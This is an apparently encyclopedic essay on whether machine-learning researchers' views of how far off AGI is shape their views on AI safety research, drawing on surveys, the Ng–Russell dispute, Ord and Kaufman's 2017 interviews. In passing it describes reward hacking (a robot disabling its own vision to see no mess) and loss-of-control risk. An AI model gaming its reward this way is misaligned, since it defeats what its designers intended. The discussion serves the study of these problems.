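# Distance to AGI and whether machine-learning researchers think AI safety is worth working on

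## What a link between distance to AGI and views on safety research would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds AI systems by training them on data, disagree about when AGI will arrive and how much new science it will take. They also disagree about AI safety research, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend. Some think it is among the most useful things a researcher could do now, and others think it is premature. Jeff Kaufman, who spent part of July 2017 asking researchers why they differed over the risks of advanced AI, suggested something like the hypothesis that they disagree about safety research because they disagree about AGI. He made the suggestion in *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017) and called the hypothesis incorrect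 a week later in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017).

Two researchers could agree that a paper is good machine learning but disagree about whether it helps with the risk from AGI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective, careless training or some other mistake in building the system. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess may switch off its own vision. The paper sorts such failures into five research problems and proposes experiments on each. A researcher who expects AGI to be so far off, and so unlike present systems, that nobody can yet prepare for it would think these experiments do nothing about the risk from AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI may come soon from systems much like those in the paper would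 count the same experiments as work on that risk.

The two readers are invented, but Kaufman described both opinions in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) and thought most machine-learning researchers held the first at the time. The paper by Amodei and colleagues is compatible with both. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without bringing in superintelligent machines, and they preferred to treat the problems as practical issues with current techniques.

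### Years and technical work

"Too far off" can refer to time or to technical work. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, given in years or as a probability by some date. *Technical distance* is the amount of new technical and conceptual work that AGI still needs, and so how unlike present systems it would be. *Distance to AGI* covers both. A greater technical distance usually means a longer timeline, because more work takes more time, but not always.

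A researcher can have a short timeline to AGI even if she thinks the technical distance is large. She might believe that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, but expect it within ten years because so much money and talent is entering the field that somebody will soon find the idea. A colleague might instead expect *prosaic AGI*, which is AGI built from present techniques and more scale, with no basic discovery about intelligence. He thinks the technical distance is small, but his timeline is long because he expects the necessary chip factories and power stations to take forty years to build.

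A researcher who expects AGI soon, but thinks it will be technically very different from today's systems, has reason to hurry. She may still hesitate over safety work because she cannot tell whether experiments on today's systems will be useful for later ones. That usefulness is called *transfer*, and it depends mostly on technical distance. Another researcher, who expects AGI to resemble today's systems but to be decades away, can count on transfer but may hesitate because he has decades to do the experiments. He might still start now. Kaufman listed a very similar position, that AGI is some way off but lessons from current systems will carry over, among the views that favour safety work today.

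A survey that asks only for a date therefore misses much of what "distance" means. The date also depends on which milestone the respondent is predicting. Surveys by the research group AI Impacts ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) uses that wording, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, repeats it with small additions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) set a lower bar for most of its respondents: machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research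 than the best human scientists. A researcher with a single view of the future could give a different date for each of these three definitions, and the phrasing of a survey's question can change the answer further.

### Important, tractable, neglected, mine to do

The other side of the supposed link is no simpler. "AI safety is worth working on" can express any of four views:

- the problem is important;
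- it is *tractable now*, meaning that work done today has a fair prospect of making progress on it;
- the field should do more on it than it does;
- I would work on it myself.

People conflate these in conversation, and studies often do too. Kaufman's *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) began by contrasting people who would strongly prioritize AI risk with a mainstream that thought working on it wasn't useful, at least for the time being. The first view is about priority and the second about tractability, so a person could consistently hold both. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview with a safety researcher, opened with the question of whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on work that purports to reduce the risk from advanced AI. A "no" could mean that the risk is small, that the work would fail, or that enough people are already doing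 it.

In studies that measure importance and tractability separately, specialists can rate a problem as important and still doubt that a modest effort today would make progress on it. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. An area counted as important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. By these definitions, eight areas were highly important but not tractable, including getting a model to reveal what it knows and protecting the integrity of the supply chain behind AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues thought these areas probably needed larger programmes running over more years.

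Grace and colleagues found a similar gap among researchers at large. Their survey summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will pursue the objective people give it rather than the one they meant, which is one statement of the *alignment problem*. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

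The step from thinking the field should do more safety work to being willing to do it oneself may be the largest of the four, because a researcher can want more of the work done and expect somebody else to do it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Only 15% chose the highest level of familiarity with the topic, the one whose label mentioned having worked on it. Having done such work is a rough measure of willingness, since some of the others may have lacked only the funding or the chance.

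Distance to AGI matters more for some of these views than for others. Technical distance matters most for tractability, because it affects whether current safety research would transfer to AGI. A timeline matters most for priority, because a problem expected in ten years competes for attention differently from one expected in eighty. Neither has to change a person's view of importance, since someone can think that AGI is a century away and that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. A study that finds a link between distance and one of the four views has therefore not shown a link with the other three.

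The word "safety" is also ambiguous. In the broad sense, safety research makes AI systems reliable, including present ones. Zhang and colleagues used it this way, describing the field as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. The narrower sense concerns *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop a capable AI system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) is closer to this second usage, since it describes the field of AI safety as concerned with long-term risks from the creation of AGI. It cites the 2016 paper on accidents as a landmark of that field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems in that 2016 paper with cases from systems already in use.

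How a survey defines safety research affects what it can detect. The first reader in the opening example favours safety research in the broad sense, so she would tick "more" on a questionnaire that used that definition, whatever she thought about AGI. Her view of the distance to AGI could hardly predict that answer, but it might predict her answer to a question about loss of control.

### Predictor, cause and crux

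Suppose someone has asked the questions properly and has separate answers on how far away researchers think AGI is and how willing they are to do safety work. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example: 100 researchers | Would do safety work | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AGI is near | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Think AGI is far | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Half of the "near" group would do safety work, compared with a tenth of the "far" group. Distance is therefore a *predictor* of willingness, meaning that knowing how far away a researcher thinks AGI is improves a guess about whether she would do the work. Without that information, the best estimate of the chance that she would is 26%. It rises to 50% if she thinks AGI is near and falls to 10% if she thinks it is far. Using these two estimates instead of 26% for everyone cuts the average squared error by about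 a fifth, from 0.192 to 0.154. The correlation between the two answers is about 0.45.

That link is strong for a survey of opinions, but it leaves much unexplained. Half of the researchers who think AGI is near still say no. Knowing how far away each researcher thinks AGI is doesn't improve yes-or-no guesses about their answers. Guessing "no" for everyone is right 74% of the time, and so is the best rule that uses distance.

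A *necessary condition* is one without which the result never occurs. In this example, thinking AGI is near is not necessary for doing safety work, because six people in the "far" group would do it. A *sufficient condition* is one that always produces the result. Thinking AGI is near is not sufficient either, because 20 people who think so would decline, possibly for good reasons. Some may expect companies to solve the problem while making products that work. Others may take the risk very seriously but doubt that experiments on current systems are the way to reduce it.

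A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would also change a person's conclusion. The term comes from a method for working through disagreements taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). If B is the belief and A is the conclusion, B is a crux when "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A" both hold for a particular person, given everything else that person believes. A belief about the distance to AGI can therefore be a crux for one researcher and irrelevant to another. It can also be a crux for many researchers without being necessary or sufficient, across the whole group, for thinking that safety research is worthwhile.

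The LessWrong forum post *training regime day 9 double crux* points out that a crux can also be a conjunction of two beliefs, neither of which would be enough alone. For example, a researcher might work on safety because she thinks both that AGI is near and that companies will not make it safe unprompted. She would stop if she became convinced that AGI is far off. But a colleague who holds neither belief would not start if he were convinced only that AGI is near. Distance to AGI would therefore look like a crux in an interview with her and a side issue in an interview with him.

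The table records each researcher only once, so it cannot show how many people are like her. It can give a figure only under generous assumptions. Suppose that beliefs about distance were assigned at random, and that coming to think AGI is near makes nobody less willing to do safety work. Then 10 researchers in 100 would do the work whatever they believed about distance, 50 would decline whatever they believed, and 40 would do it only if they thought AGI was near. Distance would be a crux for those 40, a large minority.

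Researchers' beliefs about AGI are not randomly assigned, so a link between those beliefs and views on safety research does not show that one causes the other. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli distinguishes predictive models, which need only an association between two things, from explanatory models, which treat one as the cause of the other. She observes that social scientists nearly always test causal claims with associations in observational data and rely on theory to justify the causal interpretation. It is easy to do the same here without noticing, because distance to AGI plausibly does affect willingness to work on safety. At least three other explanations could produce the same table.

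### Other explanations of a correlation

Interest in safety may lead researchers to expect AGI sooner, rather than the other way around. A researcher who is already interested in safety may read more about it and spend time among people who expect AGI soon and can argue for that view, which shortens her own timeline. The table fits this explanation equally well, since 77% of those who would do safety work think AGI is near, compared with 27% of those who would not. Grace and colleagues faced a similar problem with estimates of risk. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, while those who had thought little gave 5%. Thinking about the subject may raise the estimate, but people may also think about it because they are already worried, and Grace and colleagues did not claim to know which.

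Alternatively, a third factor may influence both answers. Suppose 39 of the hundred invented researchers come from departments where colleagues talk about AGI being near and that also hire for safety projects. Of these, 30 think AGI is near and 9 think it is far, and two thirds of each group would do safety work (20 and 6). The other 61 come from elsewhere. Of these, 10 think AGI is near and 51 think it is far, and none would do safety work. Combining the two sets gives the table above, even though within each set the share who would do safety work is the same whether they think AGI is near or far.

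Where researchers trained is one candidate for such a factor. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did. Their median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe was also higher, at 10%, against 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. A researcher who pooled the regions could mistake this regional difference for evidence that expecting HLMI sooner raises people's estimates of risk.

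The last possibility is that the correlation is partly an artefact of wording, because the question mixes the two beliefs. Field asked 111 AI experts whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Agreeing requires believing both that AGI is far away and that this makes worry pointless. Someone who expects AGI in two centuries but worries anyway would have to disagree, as would someone who expects it in five years and thinks it harmless. Some correlation between answers to this item and views on the value of safety research is therefore bound to appear, because the item already includes an attitude to risk. Field also asked whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 27% agreed. That question comes much closer to measuring technical distance alone, though a researcher who expects a new paradigm to produce AGI by 2030 would also disagree.

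## The dispute over starting early, 2014 to 2016

Field's questionnaire item was a one-sentence version of an argument that AI researchers had been making in public for ten years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines much more intelligent than people might wipe out humanity by pursuing badly chosen goals. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. People who built AI systems commonly answered that it was too early to do anything about this.

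### Ng's comparison and Etzioni's poll

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument against starting early in early 2015. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might live on Mars in a few hundred years, and pollution might then be killing them, but nobody could work on that productively today. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, but said he didn't know.

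Ng said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His evidence was that systems translating English into Chinese had already processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way. This argument is about technical distance and only loosely supports his timescale of hundreds of years.

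Ng doubted that the problem was tractable now and didn't want to work on it himself, but he did not deny that it could become serious one day. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject but did not want to be on one. By then he had also changed his wording from work to worry. He told the Fortune audience that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and his written version, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adds that nobody has landed there yet. In 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. A critic can answer the claim about work by producing some useful work, but the claim about worry is harder to test because it concerns how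 people should divide their attention.

The Mars example is persuasive partly because overcrowding there would be gradual as well as far off. A colony would take generations to become overcrowded, so the colonists would see the problem coming and lose little by starting work on it late. AGI could be just as far off but arrive with much less warning.

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field. It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next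 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity, but he had not asked the fellows about threats. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell reconstruct his reasoning in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*: he called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that anyone who expected superintelligence later than that did not think it dangerous. Ng had used AGI's technical distance to argue about whether safety work was tractable. Etzioni's inference is worse because he used a timeline to judge the size of the threat, and a catastrophe does not become smaller by coming later.

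The answer options were too coarse to distinguish a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 from one who expected it in 2500, since both would have chosen "more than 25 years". Superintelligence also requires more capability than AGI, so some of the 54 may have expected AGI much sooner.

### Russell's replies

Even if AGI is far off, the argument for leaving safety work until later also requires that people *know* this, and that either a distant problem can safely wait or nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Between 2014 and 2016, Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, disputed each of these premises.

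Russell used an example from nuclear physics to argue against claims to know how far away AGI is. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, as Dafoe and Russell tell it, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell had told the same story in November 2014 in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist, wanted society to control dangerous devices such as cheap assassination drones. He thought nobody needed to worry about an AI running them because no algorithm was good enough "for the time being".

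Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to distrust an expert who is sure that a missing idea will stay missing. But it is one case, which Russell picked because the expert was wrong, so we can't tell from it how often such experts are wrong. It also gives more reason to worry about technical distance than about timelines, because Szilard had the idea overnight but detailed designs for reactors and weapons took a few more years.

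In a 2015 review, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% probability that within ten years machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Open Philanthropy had not checked these judgements and was unsure how much weight they deserved. Still, a researcher whose best guess is 30 years, but who sees a 10% chance that it will take only ten, has some reason to prepare for the earlier date.

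Russell asked for even less. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he thought a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of catastrophe was enough, without proof. Many risks meet that standard, so it is too low to tell a researcher what to work on. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, rated computer viruses and the handling of private data as more serious than advanced AI. In *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, he said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, but that it would make sense to think about the questions "at least a little bit".

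The distance to AGI did matter to Russell. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, he considered the case for delaying safety work weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up. He avoided giving a date, however. Chace's *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* reports that he cautioned a Cambridge audience in 2015 against naive forecasts from Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip.

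### Why a distant problem might not wait

Dafoe and Russell's main answer to Etzioni was that people do not normally ignore a catastrophic risk because it is more than 25 years away. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, we should ignore climate change. They also had counterexamples to the idea that people who worry about AI must expect it soon. Russell himself was one of the fellows who answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that his book did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. Bostrom's survey, unlike Etzioni's, had asked about harm. More than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

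Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologized for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that all three agreed the risk should be judged by data. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

Climate change is an imperfect comparison, because the warming has begun and people already know the main remedy. It shows that a distant threat can still be harmful, but gives no reason to think that AI safety research must start early. Two writers gave one in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination.

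In their view, when to start depends on how far away AGI is and how long the safety work will take. If AGI is 50 years away and the work takes 10, researchers can wait 40 years. If the work takes 40, they can wait only 10. Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree by 30 years about when to start.

### Whether there was anything to do

None of this answers Ng's original complaint that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Russell partly conceded the point when he told GiveWell in February 2014 that the key obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to draft one. He thought it would probably take a few years to publish the framework and get some useful results, after which government science agencies might fund a full programme.

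By November, Russell could state one of the problems in general terms. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. Suppose an engineer asks a system to schedule a factory's machines as cheaply as possible, and the objective includes wages and fuel but not noise. If running every machine at full speed at three in the morning saves a dollar, the system will choose that schedule, however loud it is. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," Russell wrote. Grace and colleagues later put this argument to researchers in their survey.

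The description fits optimizers that already exist, so researchers could study the problem without waiting for AGI. But Ng's point about missing algorithms is a reason to doubt whether their solutions would transfer to AGI.

Open Philanthropy got more specific suggestions from two advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. They proposed work on learning human values instead of coding them by hand, building systems that can tell when their own predictions are unreliable, making machine decisions easier to understand, and keeping performance steady when the context changes. Both found it plausible that success on problems like these would reduce the risk. Amodei was then a research scientist at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. Amodei and Ng came to different views of what could be done with much the same technology.

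A researcher could also favour safety work without accepting Bostrom's scenario. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, said he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of machines improving themselves was likely. He pointed out that learning systems ran out of memory, and that one he had helped build could run for only about a week before its disks filled up. He still wanted foundations to pay for meetings on AI safety, and thought grants would draw more academics to it. His own research was on giving machines models of their own competence so that they could avoid situations too complex for them, and he had reasons to do it that didn't depend on when AGI would arrive.

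### Ord on the timing of work

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which work should come first for people who already wanted to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He agreed with the sceptics on many points.

Ord's reason for working late was what he called *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find out afterwards that AI was not the biggest risk, that she chose the wrong part of it, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. Ord therefore thought that, other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is worth more the later it comes. His argument resembles a milder form of Ng's complaint. The economist Robin Hanson later made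 his own case for waiting.

But other things are not equal. Correcting a movement's direction early, which Ord called *course setting*, reduces wasted effort. Russell's proposal that AI researchers should aim at systems provably aligned with human values, rather than at intelligence as such, would be an example. Early training is also useful for more years than late training, both for people and for organizations. And early work can lead others to do more work later. Ord thought an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of labour, because recruits bring in more recruits until the supply of interested people runs low. He warned that growing too fast could dilute a movement's values or make it collapse.

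The last consideration in favour of starting early is *serial depth*, the extent to which each step of a project depends on the one before. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research has many such steps, extra money cannot make up for a late start. This is the strongest ground for the worry that the work will take decades, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in his account. The business examples he knew required starting at most a couple of years ahead, which would not justify beginning in 2014 on a problem expected in the 2040s.

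Ord took his dates from a survey of AI experts, whose median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among the most-cited researchers), so he estimated that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He advised putting more effort over the next decade into course setting, skills and growth, and leaving more of the direct research on specific risks to later decades. He thought it quite plausible that direct research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He offered no model or data for either figure. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win the respect of academics or give a movement a focus, but he valued that research for its effect on later work.

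If Ord was right, distance to AGI affects which safety work is worth doing more than whether any is. A researcher who changes her estimate from 15 years to 40 has more reason to doubt that her experiments will be useful, but the students she trains would have more time to train others. She might leave the laboratory to teach and still think the field is just as worthwhile.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. It saw a substantial danger that later researchers would do the most important work anyway, making early efforts redundant. But it also thought that a mature research effort might take many years to build, and that some of the work would help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

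### Alexander's collection

In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected researchers' public statements in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He was responding to journalists who kept quoting the same few sceptics, including Ng, as if they spoke for the field. He listed ten prominent scientists, along with Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had made strong statements about extreme risk from AI, a near-term "singularity" of runaway machine progress, or both.

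Alexander then claimed that the two sides hardly disagreed. The sceptics repeatedly argued that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be idiotic. Alexander accepted both points and said that the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk did too. Those leaders wanted a few bright people to start on preliminary problems, without panic, and he read the sceptics as wanting the same. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". But he also thought that researchers should design precautions against even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising, much as bioethics panels had met before genetic engineering was in wide use. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a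 747, but he still considered the stakes high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small.

Alexander concluded that the camps disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. Besides the quotations, his evidence included a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk, both expected it significantly later than the surveyed experts did. In a collection of predictions compiled by Stuart Armstrong, Alexander saw no general tendency for concerned people to give earlier dates. Armstrong, who worked on AI risk, gave the latest date of all.

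These cases show that researchers could want safety work to start without expecting AGI soon. They are weaker evidence that distance made no difference, because "not near" covers a wide range. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was on Alexander's list, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. David McAllester, also on the list, thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades, though he liked the answer of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who put human-level AI between 5 and 500 years away. Whether these people expected AGI in their own lifetimes could easily have affected what they thought was worth doing, and they differed on that.

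Alexander's selection also doesn't show what a typical researcher believed. He looked for strong statements on one side, and on the other he used the sceptics whom journalists had already made famous. And the agreement about what to do was vague. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised it as the view that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good, which Ng could have accepted while still refusing to join the committee.

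Alexander thought the serious disagreement that remained was about how fast AI would improve. A researcher who expects gradual improvement can plan to deal with problems as they come up, but one who expects a *hard takeoff*, in which events move out of human control very quickly, has to finish preparing beforehand. Two researchers who both expected AGI in 2060 could therefore disagree about whether to begin safety work in 2015. However, Alexander relied on published remarks and had not asked the researchers which belief would change their minds.

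## Jeff Kaufman's interviews of July 2017: the hypothesis and its rejection

Two years after Alexander's post, Kaufman set out to ask researchers directly. He came from effective altruism rather than machine-learning research. Members of that movement try to work out where their time and money will do the most good, and some of them wanted to put AI risk near the top of the list. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, posted on 3 July 2017, he planned to spend about a month on why these members and mainstream researchers disagreed, because he thought nobody really knew. By then he had talked to one person from each camp and had more conversations lined up.

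He began with five guesses about where the disagreement might lie:

- how likely it is that AGI needs only current approaches, with fairly simple extensions and a lot of scaling;
- how valuable it is to work on problems that are probably the wrong ones, if the work teaches people something about the right ones;
- whether people need a strong theory of these systems, or only enough engineering knowledge to make them useful;
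- how closely the problem resembles normal engineering, in which case companies that want obedient products might solve it anyway;
- whether machine-learning researchers will take the risk seriously as AGI gets closer.

Only the question about current approaches is directly about distance to AGI. The question about working on the wrong problems is about transfer, and a researcher could be optimistic about transfer while thinking that AGI is very far away.

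### The paper he used as a test case

Kaufman needed an example of safety work that a sceptical researcher could judge on its technical merits, and he used the 2016 paper on accidents by Amodei and colleagues. Two of its five problems arise when the designer gives a system the wrong objective. One is *reward hacking*, as when the office robot switches off its own vision. The other is *side effects*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of guiding a system when people know what they want but can't check its work often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. *Safe exploration* means letting a robot that is still learning try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means that a robot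 trained in an office should still behave well on a factory floor.

Whether such work would help with AGI depends partly on which part of it is meant. An obvious remedy for side effects is to penalize the robot for any difference between the room's present and initial states, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then also resist changes made by anyone else. A better comparison might be with how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the system represents the room, since a spinning fan could count as either constant or constantly changing.

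The underlying problem would arise for any system that pursues an incomplete objective, as Russell had argued in 2014, but a particular penalty adjusted to the way one kind of robot represents a room could be useless for a system built on other principles. Amodei and colleagues discussed present learning methods to be concrete, but thought that similar problems, at least, were likely in other kinds of AI. They also expected some of the problems to get worse, because a system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously. They gave no evidence about future systems to support these beliefs, and Kaufman's sceptics disagreed with them.

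### Amodei and Littman

The first conversation Kaufman wrote up was with Dario Amodei, by then a research scientist at OpenAI. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei divided intelligence into predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had concentrated on prediction and action, because in tasks such as reading handwriting or winning at Go the goal is easy to specify. Amodei worried that AGI might arrive before people had much experience specifying complicated goals. He wanted researchers to work on goals now so that this part of the field kept up with the rest.

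His group had recently trained systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. It also trained a model to predict the answers, so people had to judge only the pairs where the predictions were least certain. This method is useful now because people can often recognize a good result without being able to write a formula for it. Amodei thought all safety work should have some present-day use, even to somebody with no interest in long-term risks. Researchers could then test whether it worked, which he thought made it more likely to help in the long run.

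Kaufman asked why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons if companies needed it too. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency (understanding how a system reaches its answers) pays off more in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. He added that promising directions far outnumbered researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on their interests. This convinced Kaufman that his question about normal engineering was the wrong way to think about the disagreement.

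Amodei did think the work was more important the sooner AGI might come. He thought research on goals would probably have time to catch up if AGI needed many breakthroughs or far more computing power, but that the risk was much higher if extensions of present systems and a lot of scaling were enough. Kaufman's notes don't include Amodei's own estimate of when AGI would arrive, or any distance at which he would have stopped the work.

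Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman, 2017), he expected people to build machines as smart as humans at some point, though he wasn't certain. He thought this was probably a very long time away and certainly required a great deal more technical and conceptual work. Using deep learning had made him less impressed with it, because the results he tried to replicate often depended on many settings being in just the right range. He concluded that AGI was still too many breakthroughs away for anyone to work productively on reducing the risk now.

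Littman had skimmed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thought getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and was working on it himself. But he didn't think it would help with long-term safety, because nobody yet knew anything about what AGI would look like. He and Amodei therefore favoured some of the same research for different reasons, and a questionnaire with a broad definition of safety research might have recorded them as agreeing.

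He had another complaint, which applies however far away AGI is. He worried that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but untested in the world. If nobody can tell whether such work is progress, he argued, it probably isn't. He gave the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an example. Amodei's insistence on testable work partly answers this complaint, but not Littman's doubt about transfer.

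### The hypothetical that Littman could not enter

Kaufman then tried to find out whether Littman and Amodei disagreed about safety because they disagreed about the technical distance to AGI. He asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current technologies and no fundamental discovery. Littman found this very hard to imagine because it was so far from what he believed. He thought he probably still wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he was very unsure.

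To test whether Littman's belief about distance was a crux, Kaufman needed to know what Littman would conclude without it. He had learned only that Littman held the belief and gave it as his reason for rejecting the work. If Littman had a second objection that was sufficient on its own, he could have come to expect prosaic AGI and still rejected safety work. Littman's tentative answer suggests that he may have had one, but it is weak evidence because he was guessing about a situation he couldn't picture.

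The question also changed the subject slightly, since Littman had originally concluded that the problem was not tractable now, but his answer to the hypothetical was about urgency. He could have come to think that researchers could make progress on loss of control while still ranking other problems above it. In that case, the distance to AGI would have been a crux for his view of the problem's tractability but not its priority.

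Asking more people the same question would not have solved this. The researchers most confident that AGI is far away will usually find it hardest to imagine the opposite, and theirs is the objection the hypothesis is meant to explain. An easier hypothetical might have helped, such as asking Littman to imagine a small chance of prosaic AGI instead of a certainty, and Kaufman's next version took that form.

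### Three camps and two thresholds

On 10 July, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, Kaufman sorted the people he had met or read into three camps. The first thought it was too soon to work on AGI safety. The second wanted to make current systems safer. He thought this view was especially common among AGI researchers, less common among other machine-learning researchers, and uncommon among practitioners. The third, which he associated mainly with MIRI, wanted a theory of intelligence and decision-making from which people could build a provably safe AGI.

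Kaufman thought the main difference between people who wanted to make present systems safer and people who considered it too soon was that the first group expected AGI to resemble those systems. He attributed the disagreement with MIRI to machine-learning researchers mostly doubting that theory could advance without constant tests on real systems, while MIRI's supporters doubted that observation without a proof was enough to trust an AGI. Two people could agree about how far away AGI is and still disagree on either point.

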